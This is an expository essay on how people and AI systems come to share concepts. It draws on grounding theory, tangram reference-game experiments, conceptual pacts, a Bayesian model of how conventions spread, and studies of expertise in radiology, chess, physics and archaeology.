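# Shared concepts and communication between human experts and AI systems

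## What does it mean to share a concept?

A concept, in this research, is a way of grouping things, with or without a name, that guides how a person or machine sorts, predicts and acts. Two or more parties share a concept when they group things in the same way, which lets them talk, predict and act together using few words. The study of how people come to share concepts belongs mostly to psychology, linguistics and philosophy. Computer scientists have joined in because doctors, chess players and engineers now work with AI systems, which sort cases by criteria that nobody wrote down and that may not match an expert's.

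Two radiologists are looking at a chest CT scan. One says, "Ground-glass nodule, right upper lobe, eight millimetres." The other asks, "Repeat in six months?" and the first nods. An outsider would need much more explanation. "Ground-glass" describes a hazy grey patch in the lung through which the blood vessels still show. If the haze hides the vessels, radiologists call it consolidation. A ground-glass patch can come from infection, bleeding or fluid, and it often clears up. One that stays may be an early cancer, usually a slow-growing one, so the normal next step is another scan some months later, not surgery.

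The exchange works only if both radiologists know the term, use it for the same patches and expect the same things to follow. Each must also be able to rely on the other to do all three.

### Word, sorting, inference

Sharing a concept can mean using the same word. A medical student picks up "ground-glass" within a week on the ward, but may then apply it to any grey haze, including consolidation and the harmless greying of a lung in a patient who breathed out during the scan. The student and the radiologist then use the same word for different sets of scans.

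Sharing a concept can also mean sorting cases the same way. This does not require a shared word. A German radiologist who says *Milchglas* points at the same patches as an English-speaking one who says "ground glass". Nor does it imply shared medical knowledge. Someone with no medical training could practise on a few hundred marked pictures and perhaps sort new ones rather well, without knowing that the patch might be a cancer or that a solid part growing inside it would be a worrying sign. A program that learns only to label scans is in much the same position.

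Sharing a concept can also mean drawing the same inferences from how cases are sorted and acting on them in the same way. Even two specialists can differ in this. They might mark exactly the same patches on every scan, but if one of them works in a hospital full of transplant patients, whose immune systems are weak, she may think of infection first where her colleague thinks of a tumour.

Which of these is needed depends on the task. Searching an archive of reports requires only a shared word. Counting cases across two hospitals requires both hospitals to sort cases the same way. A surgeon who acts on a radiologist's phone call without seeing the scan also needs to draw the same inferences from the word as the radiologist does.

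### Common ground and grounding

Suppose the first radiologist mistakes her colleague for a visiting lawyer. He has the concept, in every sense above, but she will not use the term because she does not know that he has it. She and her colleague lack common ground, which the psychologists Clark and Brennan describe in *Grounding in Communication* (1991) as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Clark and Brennan compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to coordinate on content (the same Mozart piece) and on process (when to come in, how loud to play). The players cannot begin to coordinate on content without a great deal of common ground.

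People build common ground as they talk, through a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. The speaker and the listener try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence and had not yet succeeded in asking it. Barbara might have missed it, noticed only that he spoke, heard the words without understanding them, or understood what he meant, and he could not tell which until she responded.

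People give each other evidence of understanding by saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention and by starting a next turn that fits. A fitting next turn also prevents a regress. If every "uh huh" needed another in return, the acknowledgments would never end, whereas an answer both accepts the question and moves the conversation on. A fitting turn is usually better evidence, too. If one radiologist says "ground-glass" and a second replies "Repeat in six months?", the reply is much stronger evidence than a nod that he understood the term, because someone who had merely heard the words would be unlikely to come up with it.

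How much evidence of understanding people want depends on their purpose. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, someone taking down a book's identification number repeats "F six two" back and waits for a "yes", while people need less evidence when they gossip casually.

### I know that you know that I know

"Mutual" is a difficult word, as *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) shows with a story about a Marx Brothers festival at the Roxy cinema. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on that night, and they discuss it. The late edition corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*. Ann sees the correction but has no reason to think that Bob has. If she now asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will think of the wrong film, so she needs to know that he knows which film is showing.

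That is not enough either. Let Bob see the correction first and circle it in red. Ann finds the circled notice later, and Bob is unaware that she has. Both of them now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Her question still misfires, because Bob thinks that she still believes the old listing and takes her to mean *A Day at the Races*. She needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall build further versions (one needs a mirror) and give a recipe for defeating any finite number of levels. Mutual knowledge of a fact *p* therefore seems to require an endless list, in a definition they take from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer:

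- A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*.
- A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*.
- A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that B knows that *p*.
- And so on without end.

If each line takes even a moment to check, Ann should never get her question out. People manage such questions in a few seconds.

Clark and Marshall doubt that people solve the problem by checking the first few lines and stopping. They write that anything beyond the fourth condition on Ann's side of the list can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". Evidence from children also counts against the idea. Six- to eight-year-olds often use phrases like "the movie" properly, but in one study fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon in which one person thinks about what another thinks about the first one's thoughts. Clark and Marshall admit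 that this evidence is not conclusive, since such studies ask children to talk about the levels explicitly, which is harder than using them.

Their own answer is that people look for one good piece of evidence and let it stand in for the whole list. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Call this situation *G*. It makes the candle mutual knowledge if three conditions hold, which Clark and Marshall adapt from the philosopher David Lewis:

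1. Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that *G* holds.
2. *G* indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe this.
3. *G* indicates to both of them that there is a candle on the table.

From here Ann could work out any line of the endless list, so she does not need to work out any. In *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, Clark (1996) quotes Lewis's own warning that the list is "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

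Being in the same place is the strongest evidence of this kind. Ann only has to assume that Bob is awake, rational and looking when she is. Conversation is somewhat weaker evidence, because after Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", she must also assume that Bob understood her. Two strangers who have neither can rely on belonging to the same community. They must mutually know that they both belong to it and that everybody in it knows the thing in question. The radiologists use several kinds of evidence at once, since they can both see the scan and they both know what "ground-glass" means from their profession.

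An outsider can infer much less than a colleague from knowing someone's profession. When Clark learns that a woman at a party is an ophthalmologist, he can assume that she knows the anatomy, diseases and treatment of the eye, but he knows few of the details himself. Another ophthalmologist could assume that she knows those details and start using the field's terms.

Clark adds a case that will matter for machines. He and his son each believe that they mutually believe Clark will be home at six. Clark believes this because of a note he left, which his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note, which Clark never got. They agree, and their beliefs about the time are correct, but only by luck, because they have no shared basis for them.

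### Pacts and conventions

Some shared names last an afternoon between two people, while others become standard across a whole profession. Lewis discussed the lasting kind in *Convention* (1969). He started from a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Each wants to go where the other will go, which is where the other expects him to go, and so on. Clark and Marshall explain that if the two keep meeting at one spot, such as the lost-and-found booth at Grand Central Station, they grow more confident of finding each other there, and the booth may become their convention. Another spot would have worked as well, but they go to the booth because each expects the other there and both know it. Lewis argued that a language is in part a system of such regularities. Radiologists could have settled on "frosted" for the hazy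 patches, but a radiologist says "ground-glass" because the others do.

People who have never met can share a convention. *From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an English speaker who can order an "espresso" at any café in the United States and expect roughly the same drink. A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to see and name a thing, so other people may not understand it. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a reference game, an experiment in which one person describes items so that another can pick them out. One pair needed 54 words to identify an abstract figure in the first round. By the sixth, they needed only "stair climber" and "okay", which would not tell an outsider which figure they meant.

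The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that communication depends entirely on such passing agreements, and he concluded that "there is no such thing as a language". Hawkins and colleagues disagree. In their account, people learn what a word means to each partner separately, and conventions are the stable expectations they generalize from many partners and apply to the next stranger. This account fits the radiologists better than Davidson's does, since two radiologists who had never met could have had the same exchange.

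### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine described the limits of judging whether two parties share a concept by watching what they say and do. In his example, a linguist visits a people whose language no outsider knows. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker might mean the parts of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and would say "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions. Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" does not settle the matter either, because the linguist must already have translated "same", and an odd translation of "same" can make an odd translation of "gavagai" fit the speaker's answers.

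Quine went further and held that two complete translations of a language could conflict even if both fit everything its speakers would ever say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected that more than one theory fits the data in every science, and that translation is no different. The practical problem remains whether Quine or Chomsky is right.

A student and a radiologist may agree on how to label 200 scans even if they use different criteria. The student may be looking for vessels that show through the haze, or may be going by brightness alone. If every patch of medium brightness in the set has visible vessels, the 200 agreements don't show which feature the student is using. Twenty scans with patches of the same brightness but hidden vessels probably would. A tester therefore has to think of rival explanations beforehand and choose cases where they predict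 different answers, and even then she can rule out only the explanations she thought of. She also has to ask what the student would expect and do next, because agreement on labels tests only whether the student can sort scans.

Experiments on common ground need an even stricter design. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in *Discourse Processes*, proposes that experimenters hold constant the information two people have and vary only whether it is common ground. If two radiologists understand each other but a radiologist and a student do not, the student may simply lack the facts. A better comparison pairs two radiologists both times and varies whether each knows the other is a radiologist.

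A further problem is that an AI system built from human writing can pick up its partner's terms and keep using them, as people do when they have understood each other, but it may only be repeating them (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* therefore tests whether the actions of a person and an AI system fit together as they solve a puzzle.

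### What a language model has to go on

The AI systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. During training, a computer compares the network's prediction of the next piece of a text with the real one and adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction, repeating this over an enormous quantity of writing. Most models are then trained further to hold a conversation, and many can also take images as input.

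Text enters the network in fragments, each a word or part of a word. Each fragment has an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents it. Fragments that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The network passes these embeddings through many layers of calculation, which mix in information from the rest of the text. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The embedding of "glass" is the same in every sentence, but the activations differ between a chest report and an advertisement for shower doors.

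Researchers can record an AI system's activations in far more detail than anyone can record a colleague's thoughts. But Quine's problem still applies, because a pattern of activations that appears with every ground-glass scan in a collection also appears with whatever else those scans have in common.

A radiologist develops her concepts by looking at scans for years, learning weeks later what the biopsy found, and hearing from surgeons when she was wrong. A language model learns mostly from what people wrote for each other. Doctors write reports for other doctors, so they leave out what their readers already know. Textbooks supply a lot of this missing knowledge, and captioned pictures supply some more. Experiments are needed to find out how much is still missing.

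The evidence that people use to judge each other's knowledge also works less well on a model. The user and the model can both draw on their conversation and any files the user has supplied, but community membership is a weaker guide to what the model knows. A radiologist who can define "ground-glass" correctly can almost certainly recognise it on a scan and say what to do about it, because the same training taught her all of that. A model's correct definition is much weaker evidence that it can do the rest, so a radiologist who wants to rely on the model has to check whether it can.

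## How do two people settle on a short name for something new?

Radiologists learn the term "ground-glass" from other radiologists, but someone had to use it first, and someone else had to work out what it meant. Psychologists study this step with reference games, in which a director describes unfamiliar items to a matcher. An early study, *Changes in Reference Phrases as a Function of Frequency of Usage in Social Interaction* (Krauss and Weinheimer, 1964), found that people shorten their descriptions of a figure as they keep referring to it. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) adds that this happened only when the listener could answer. In a later experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, people who talked into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less.

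### Twelve figures and a screen

Much of the later research uses Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's version of the game. Two students, a director and a matcher, sit at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each has the same 12 cards, and each card shows a tangram, a black silhouette formed from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. Many of the figures look vaguely like people. The director's cards are in a set order, and the director has to get the matcher to arrange her shuffled cards the same way. They can talk as much as they like. The experimenters then reorder the cards and the pair repeats the task, for six trials in all. Eight pairs needed about 25 minutes each and misplaced only 2% of the figures.

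One director introduced a figure on the first trial as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial he asked, "the person ice skating that has two arms?" On the third he used nearly the same words as a statement. From the fourth trial on he called it "the ice skater", and on the sixth he said only that. The other pairs shortened their descriptions in the same way. Directors used 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, with the biggest drop between the first and second trials. They also took fewer turns per figure, down from 3.7 to about one.

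Descriptions get shorter within a trial partly through elimination, because the last card on the table needs hardly any description. From the first card to the twelfth, they shortened by 4.6 words per card on the first trial, 1.0 on the second and only 0.4 on the sixth. Elimination alone would have produced an equally steep decline on every trial. By the sixth, the pairs had names that worked almost regardless of which other cards were left.

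### How a description becomes a name

The ice skater was unusually easy, because that director never needed a second turn. The matcher helped describe the figure that became the "stair climber". The director mentioned someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other. The matcher asked whether there was a slanted diamond on the right, and the director agreed that it seemed to be coming off the back.

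Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs break this process into steps:

1. The director presents a description.
2. The matcher accepts it, either by saying something like "okay" or by letting the conversation move on.
3. If she does not accept it, one of them changes it. They can repair it (correct a mistake), expand it (add a detail) or replace it (start again from another way of seeing the figure).
4. The other person judges the new version, and they repeat step 3 until both accept.
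5. On the next trial, the director starts from the version they accepted.

One director called a figure "the rabbit". When the matcher answered only with a drawn-out "uh", the director expanded the description, adding that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Another director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. His matcher offered a replacement, asking whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. The director said yes with relief, and on the next trial he used the matcher's name, "the guy pointing to the left".

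Such detours soon became rare. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first trial and on 3% in the last. The share of placements made with the simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% to 84%.

The grammar changed too. On the first trial, directors said what a figure looked like. After that, they mostly used "the", as in "the ice skater", which presupposes that the matcher already knows which figure it is. In a pilot experiment with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" straight away, because they could expect the matcher to see a zebra too. But different people saw the skating figure as a ballerina or as a person leaning left with a tail, so on the first trial the pair had to agree on how to see it before they could name it.

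### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose a principle of least collaborative effort, by which two people try to minimise the work they do between them, from the start of a reference until both accept it. A rough description and one question from the listener can take the pair less work than a perfect description would take the speaker. This would explain why people knowingly say something inadequate, such as "what's-his-name", or offer half a description and wait. Older theories, which held that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will pick out the right thing, do not explain this behaviour.

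Directors often cannot produce a perfect description. They may not have time to plan one, or it may be too complicated for the matcher to take in at once. They may also not know what the matcher will find clear, as is usual with a new figure, and then the easiest method is to try a description and see whether the matcher understands it.

The principle also helps explain which descriptions last. A single picture is easier to agree on than a list of parts, and by the sixth trial 77% of references relied only on what the figure resembled, with no mention of squares or triangles. Pairs shortened descriptions by cutting details, so an angel flying away with two arms became "the angel". Sometimes they kept one part of a longer phrase, so "the graduate at the podium" became "the graduate". They rarely relied on temporary facts such as a figure's place in the last round, which the next shuffle would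 change.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs have no unit for collaborative effort. They count words and turns, but thinking of a name like "ballerina" and searching the table for the right card also take effort. Without a way to add these up, researchers can easily call almost any habit of speech economical after the fact.

### Keeping a name that says too much

People can also keep using a specific name when they no longer need to. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Brennan and Clark used everyday objects. As Hawkins and colleagues recount, a speaker who had to pick out a shoe among quite different things said "the shoe". When the experimenters put it among other shoes, the speaker had to be more specific and said "the pennyloafer". The experimenters then brought back the original set, and many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer" even though "the shoe" would have been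 enough.

Reusing one's own or a partner's earlier words is called lexical entrainment. Brennan and Clark explain it by conceptual pacts, in which a pair agrees to treat an object as, for example, a pennyloafer. If the speaker then calls it something else, her partner may wonder whether she means a different object, so keeping the longer word can save the pair effort. In another of their experiments, speakers who got a new partner, with whom they had no pact, returned to the plainer word more often than speakers who kept the same partner.

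### People who only listen

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had a third person listen to the director and matcher and arrange the same figures without speaking. These overhearers made more mistakes than the matchers, even when they heard the whole conversation, and those who missed the opening rounds did worse than those who listened from the start. This suggests that a name is not just a code that the director transmits, because then anyone who heard everything should have learned it as well as the matcher did.

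On the collaborative account, overhearers do worse than matchers because the director stops explaining as soon as the matcher has found the figure, when an overhearer may still be looking for it. An overhearer also cannot ask questions such as "kind of standing up?" Overhearers still do far better than chance because the figure does look somewhat like a person climbing stairs. A pact narrows what a description means but seldom gives the words a wholly new meaning.

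Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied the same situation from the director's side. Each director did six trials with one matcher, then six more with a second matcher, who had spent the first six in one of four places. The last column of the table shows the share of figures that directors introduced as if the second matcher already knew them, with phrases like "the stair climber" or just "stair climber".

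| Where the second matcher had been | Words per figure, last trial with first matcher | Words per figure, first trial with second matcher | Introduced as already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent, with a view of the cards | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| In the next room, watching the cards and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| In the same room, listening without a view of the cards | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
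| Elsewhere, doing another task | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

Directors explained more to the people watching by video than to those beside the director, although they knew both had the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that speakers trust common ground more when the listener was a party to the conversation, even a silent one. The evidence is moderate. Each condition had only eight groups, the video watchers came from a different university, and the difference in the number of words just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the difference in time is clear.

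The bottom row shows that the directors' own practice helped little. On the first trial with a second matcher, who was new to the task, they needed about 30 words per figure, compared with 41 on the first trial with the original matcher. On later trials, the word counts for the two matchers were almost the same. No director tried to save words by announcing a name for the next round.

### Could it all be priming?

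In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004), Pickering and Garrod offer a simpler explanation of why partners use the same words. They argue that much of the process is automatic. Hearing a word primes it, so it comes to mind more easily the next time. Because each partner primes the other, their words and eventually their ways of picturing the situation grow alike, without either having to keep track of what the other knows. This would explain why people pick up each other's terms so quickly and effortlessly.

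Priming alone has trouble explaining what happens when the partner changes, though. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors went back to long descriptions when the newcomer knew nothing about the earlier trials. If priming were the whole explanation, a director who had just said "stair climber" on several trials in a row should have said it to any new partner. Who the partner is also affects listeners. In *When Conceptual Pacts Are Broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had a speaker establish a name for an object with a listener, and then had either that speaker or a new one use a different name. Listeners were slower to find the object when the original speaker changed the name than when a new speaker used the different name. If only the familiarity of the words mattered, the delay should have been the same with both speakers.

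A more careful version of the automatic account can explain some of this. Seeing a particular person may remind speakers of the words they used in that person's company, through ordinary memory and without any reasoning about common ground. This fits the results in the table rather well, because the silent partner beside the director was visible whenever the director said "stair climber", and the one watching by video was not.

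Some evidence also suggests that people neglect their partner's point of view in the first moments of comprehension. Keysar and colleagues asked listeners to move objects on a set of shelves, some of them hidden from the speaker. When the speaker asked for the small candle, listeners often looked first at a smaller one that only they could see. Later studies cast doubt on the conclusion that listeners start from their own point of view, and Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, still call the role of common ground in real-time comprehension controversial. The dispute is mainly about the first instants of comprehension. Over the seconds a director takes to describe a figure, the partner clearly matters, and priming probably helps by making a recent name easy to recall.

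### From one partner to a community

If every name stayed with the pair that made it, people would need 40-word descriptions again with each new partner. Hawkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Fay and colleagues (2010) in which drawings, rather than names, spread through a community. Communities of eight people played a game like Pictionary in pairs, until each person had played with all seven others. People went back to detailed drawings with their first few new partners, but with later partners their opening drawings were already close to the simplified ones they had settled on before. Only four communities took part, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger experiment and built a model of how this spread could happen.

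In the model, a speaker has beliefs on two levels. Θ (theta) stands for what words mean in the community at large, and φₖ (phi) for what they mean to one partner, *k*. Dₖ is the record of what has happened with that partner: which figure the director meant, what she said and which one the matcher chose. The speaker revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

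The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of a particular pair of beliefs, one about the partner and one about the community, given what has happened. The right side has three factors: how well the belief about the partner predicts what happened, how common such a partner would be in such a community, and how plausible the belief about the community was beforehand. With a stranger, the speaker has no record to draw on, so her expectations come entirely from her beliefs about the community. Each round with a partner changes her beliefs about that partner a good deal and her beliefs about everyone else a little.

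She chooses her words by weighing their chance of success against their length:

value of a phrase = (1 − *w*) × log(chance that the partner picks the right item) − *w* × cost of saying it

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much she cares about brevity. She doesn't know exactly what words mean to her partner, so she averages the value over the possible meanings. Early on, a short phrase is likely to fail, so extra detail is worth the added length. Once she is confident that "stair climber" works, she no longer needs the extra detail.

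A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a name can survive a change of partner. Suppose a director's experience is limited to five people, one of whom would take "stair climber" to mean this figure. She gives a stranger a 1 in 5 chance of understanding the name, so she describes the figure at length. After six trials she is practically certain that her first partner understands it. But that partner adds only one person to her experience, so the chance for the next stranger rises to just 2 in 6, and she describes the figure at length again, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors did. If the second and third partners also adopt "stair climber", the chance for a fourth is 4 in 8, and she may well try the short name first. If the second partner had insisted on "the dancer" instead, the chance for the third would have dropped to 2 in 7, and "stair climber" might have remained a name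 she shared only with her first partner.

The same formula predicts both that speakers return to long descriptions with a new partner and that a name spreads slowly through a group. Speakers can also have different expectations of different kinds of people. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a doctor should be less sure that a new patient will understand "sclerotic aorta" than that a new colleague will. But the model starts with a list of possible meanings, so it doesn't explain how the tangram players first found a way of seeing each figure.

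### Does a pact cover new figures?

In the simplest version of the model, each phrase refers to one object on the table. "Stair climber" would then work like a pet's name, which does not extend to similar-looking animals. But the phrase might instead express a way of seeing that the partners can apply to figures they have never discussed. Only then would they share a concept, in the sense that they would sort new cases the same way.

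In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether pairs extend the names they settle on to other figures. The 151 pairs communicated by typing. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played five rounds of a reference game with ten other tangrams, swapping roles after each round. Five of the ten were targets in every round, and the other five were targets only once. Afterward, the partners described the original 20 for each other, without feedback. Every tangram in the game had two lookalikes among the 20, so a pair that had settled on "man" for one figure might later use the word for its lookalikes too.

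Ji and colleagues measured how alike two descriptions were by turning each into an embedding, here one list of numbers for the whole text, and comparing the lists. Identical texts score 1. The score for partners' descriptions of lookalikes rose by 0.03 after the game. The change is small, but with so many pairs it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This convergence could have another cause, however. People wrote the first descriptions alone and the last ones for a partner, after much practice. Both partners may have learned to write plainer descriptions, which would be more alike even without a pact. Comparing lookalikes of the repeated figures with lookalikes of the figures discussed only once is therefore more informative. Ji and colleagues report a larger gain for lookalikes of the repeated figures, but their statistics conflict. They call the difference not significant, yet also give a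 Bayes factor of 15.53, which they count as strong evidence for it. Their estimate of 0.01 also lies outside its own interval of −0.01 to 0.00, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the partners' descriptions grew more alike, but weaker evidence that their pacts were the reason.

The more a new figure looked like one from the game, the more people described it in the same terms, and the effect was steeper among the closest lookalikes. This roughly fits a well-known law of generalization by the psychologist Roger Shepard, but people would describe lookalikes in similar words even without a pact. Comparing descriptions from before and after the game helps separate the game's effect from that of resemblance alone. A new figure's resemblance to the game figures had more influence on how closely partners' descriptions agreed after the game than before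 it.

Some figures were easier from the start because they were more codable, meaning that people name them more briefly and consistently. Most people would call one tangram a dog, while another might be a lizard, a robot hand or a lighter. Pairs described the codable figures in fewer words and identified them faster and more accurately. Partners' descriptions of new figures became more alike after the game, but Ji and colleagues found no sign that codability affected how much.

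## How do members of an expert community come to share concepts?

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students needed only a few minutes to agree on "the ice skater", because a partner who heard the name could usually see a skater in the silhouette at once. A first-year radiology student may still see only grey when a colleague points to a patch on a scan and names it. She has to learn to see the patch before she can use its name, and she has to see it the same way as thousands of radiologists she will never meet.

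### What a chess master sees

Psychologists first measured this kind of learning in chess. Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead. But after seeing a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly from memory, and weaker players could not.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces and made no sense to him. On nine quieter positions, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. When Chase and Simon arranged the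 pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master can't simply have had a better memory.

Chase and Simon explain chess masters' memory for positions by chunks, groups of items that someone recognises and remembers as single units. Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so a beginner who remembers each piece separately soon runs out of room, whereas a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can remember more than 20. They suppose that the master keeps only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory, though he may have no word for the label.

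To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, they filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view, and assumed that a player took in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance tended to be neighbours, to share a colour or to defend each other. For example, pairs of neighbouring pieces of the same type and colour that defend each other, mostly pawns in chains, made up 23% of consecutive placements within a glance, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. The figure was 0.9% when the player looked back at the board between the two pieces. When players worked from memory, pauses of more than about two seconds divided the pieces in a similar way.

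Gobet and Simon (1996) pooled later experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that stronger players do keep a slight advantage on random boards, which corrects the earlier result. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, the likely reason is that a random board still contains a few small familiar patterns by chance. This explanation fits the idea of chunks rather well.

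Chase and Simon tested only one master, so their experiment cannot show whether two masters divide a board the same way. Masters probably do to some extent, since they study the same openings and published games. Checking this requires several experts and a task that lets each of them group items freely.

### Inclined planes and conservation of energy

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser ran a sorting task in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). They put 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook on cards and gave them to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Each participant grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways, without solving them.

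The undergraduates and the doctoral students made about the same number of piles but grouped the problems differently. The undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them. One explained that the problems in a pile were about blocks on an inclined plane. The doctoral students sorted the problems by the physical principle that would solve them. They might put a block on an inclined plane together with an object on a spring, because conservation of energy solves both.

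Textbook problems that look alike often call for the same method, so a pile of inclined-plane problems could come from sorting by objects or by principles. Chi and colleagues therefore wrote 20 further problems in which they varied the objects and the principle separately. Two problems might both have blocks and pulleys, for example, while one needed Newton's second law and the other conservation of energy. This remedies Quine's problem, because the rival explanations now predict different piles. They tested only a few people on this second set, and again a beginner sorted by objects and an expert by principles, while a student with intermediate training used a mixture of the two.

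Neither the chess study nor the physics study followed anyone over time, so perhaps the students who saw principles early were the ones who stayed for a doctorate. The intermediate student's mixed sorting suggests that people do change, but that is only one student. If training does make physicists sort problems alike, it must be similar everywhere, because physicists who learned in different countries would otherwise have no reason to make the same piles.

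### Model cases

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists get their shared concepts mainly from shared examples. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he calls these examples "exemplars". They are solved problems that everyone in a field meets as a student, in lectures, laboratories and examinations, and at the ends of textbook chapters. Physics students, for example, all work through problems about the inclined plane, the pendulum and the orbits of the planets.

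Kuhn starts from a common complaint. A student reads a chapter, feels that she has understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the exercises. She knows the law that force equals mass times acceleration, *f* = *ma*, but physicists rarely use it in that form. For a falling stone they write

*mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²)

and for a simple pendulum

*mg* sin θ = −*ml*(d²θ/d*t*²)

where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen, *l* the length of the pendulum and θ its angle from the vertical. Nothing in *f* = *ma* tells her which quantities to put in for a new set-up. According to Kuhn, she learns this by coming to see the new problem as like one she has already solved. He thinks that scientists do the same in research. Galileo saw a ball that rolls down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum, and later physicists extended the likeness to water flowing out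 of a tank.

Kuhn's account explains how physicists can sort problems the same way without having agreed on a definition. But any two things are alike in some respect, so someone has to tell the learner which similarities count. The undergraduates in Chi and colleagues' study had done many of the same exercises as the doctoral students, but had learned to group problems by their inclined planes. In a later essay, *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), Kuhn imagines a small boy, Johnny, learning to tell swans from geese and ducks on a walk through a zoo with his father. Johnny points at birds and names them, and his father corrects his mistakes but never defines "swan".

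### Correction on the spot

The anthropologist Charles Goodwin filmed adults learning in much the same way at a field school for archaeologists. In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) describes a professor, Ann, and a student, Sue, mapping the layers of earth in the side of a pit. Sue's job is to measure points along the surface and call out the numbers for Ann to plot. Ann asks for the ground surface "to about ninety". Sue moves her tape measure towards the 90 mark, and Ann says "No" before Sue has read out a number. Ann wants Sue to measure every point between zero and 90 where the line of the surface bends.

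Ann tells Sue to measure wherever there is "a change in slope". Sue says "Mmkay" and moves the tape too far again. Ann then reaches into the pit, points to a spot "where it stops being flat", and points out others. As Goodwin remarks, Sue already knew what a change in slope was, but she did not know what counted as one in this wall of dirt, on a map of this kind. Because Sue had to act on the phrase, Ann could see the misunderstanding, which an "uh huh" would have hidden, and correct it at once.

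The archaeologists also have tools that help them apply their categories consistently. When a wooden post rots away, it leaves a slightly different colour in the soil, and an archaeologist who thinks she has found such a stain draws a line round it with her trowel so that others can see it too. To record the colour of soil, students wet a sample and hold it behind a hole in a page of the Munsell chart, a book of standard colour patches used by archaeologists worldwide. Matching is difficult because the patches are glossy, unlike soil, and many samples fall between two patches. Students can disagree about the same soil, but the form they fill in has room only for an answer, so later readers never learn of the doubt. *Practices of Color Classification* (1996) adds that the archaeologists have several ways of identifying the same colour, each for a different use.

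Junior members of a community sometimes correct senior ones, as well as the reverse. Jacoby and Gonzales (1991), in *The Constitution of Expert-Novice in Scientific Discourse*, studied about 60 hours of video of a university physics group. In one meeting, Ron, the professor, tells Miguel, a doctoral student, to put full references on his slides, and by the next week Miguel has done so. At other moments a junior member knows more, and the others treat him or her accordingly, as one might expect in a group where a theorist directed students doing experiments. Correction by junior members also gives a community a way to change its concepts, which it would lack if students only copied their teachers.

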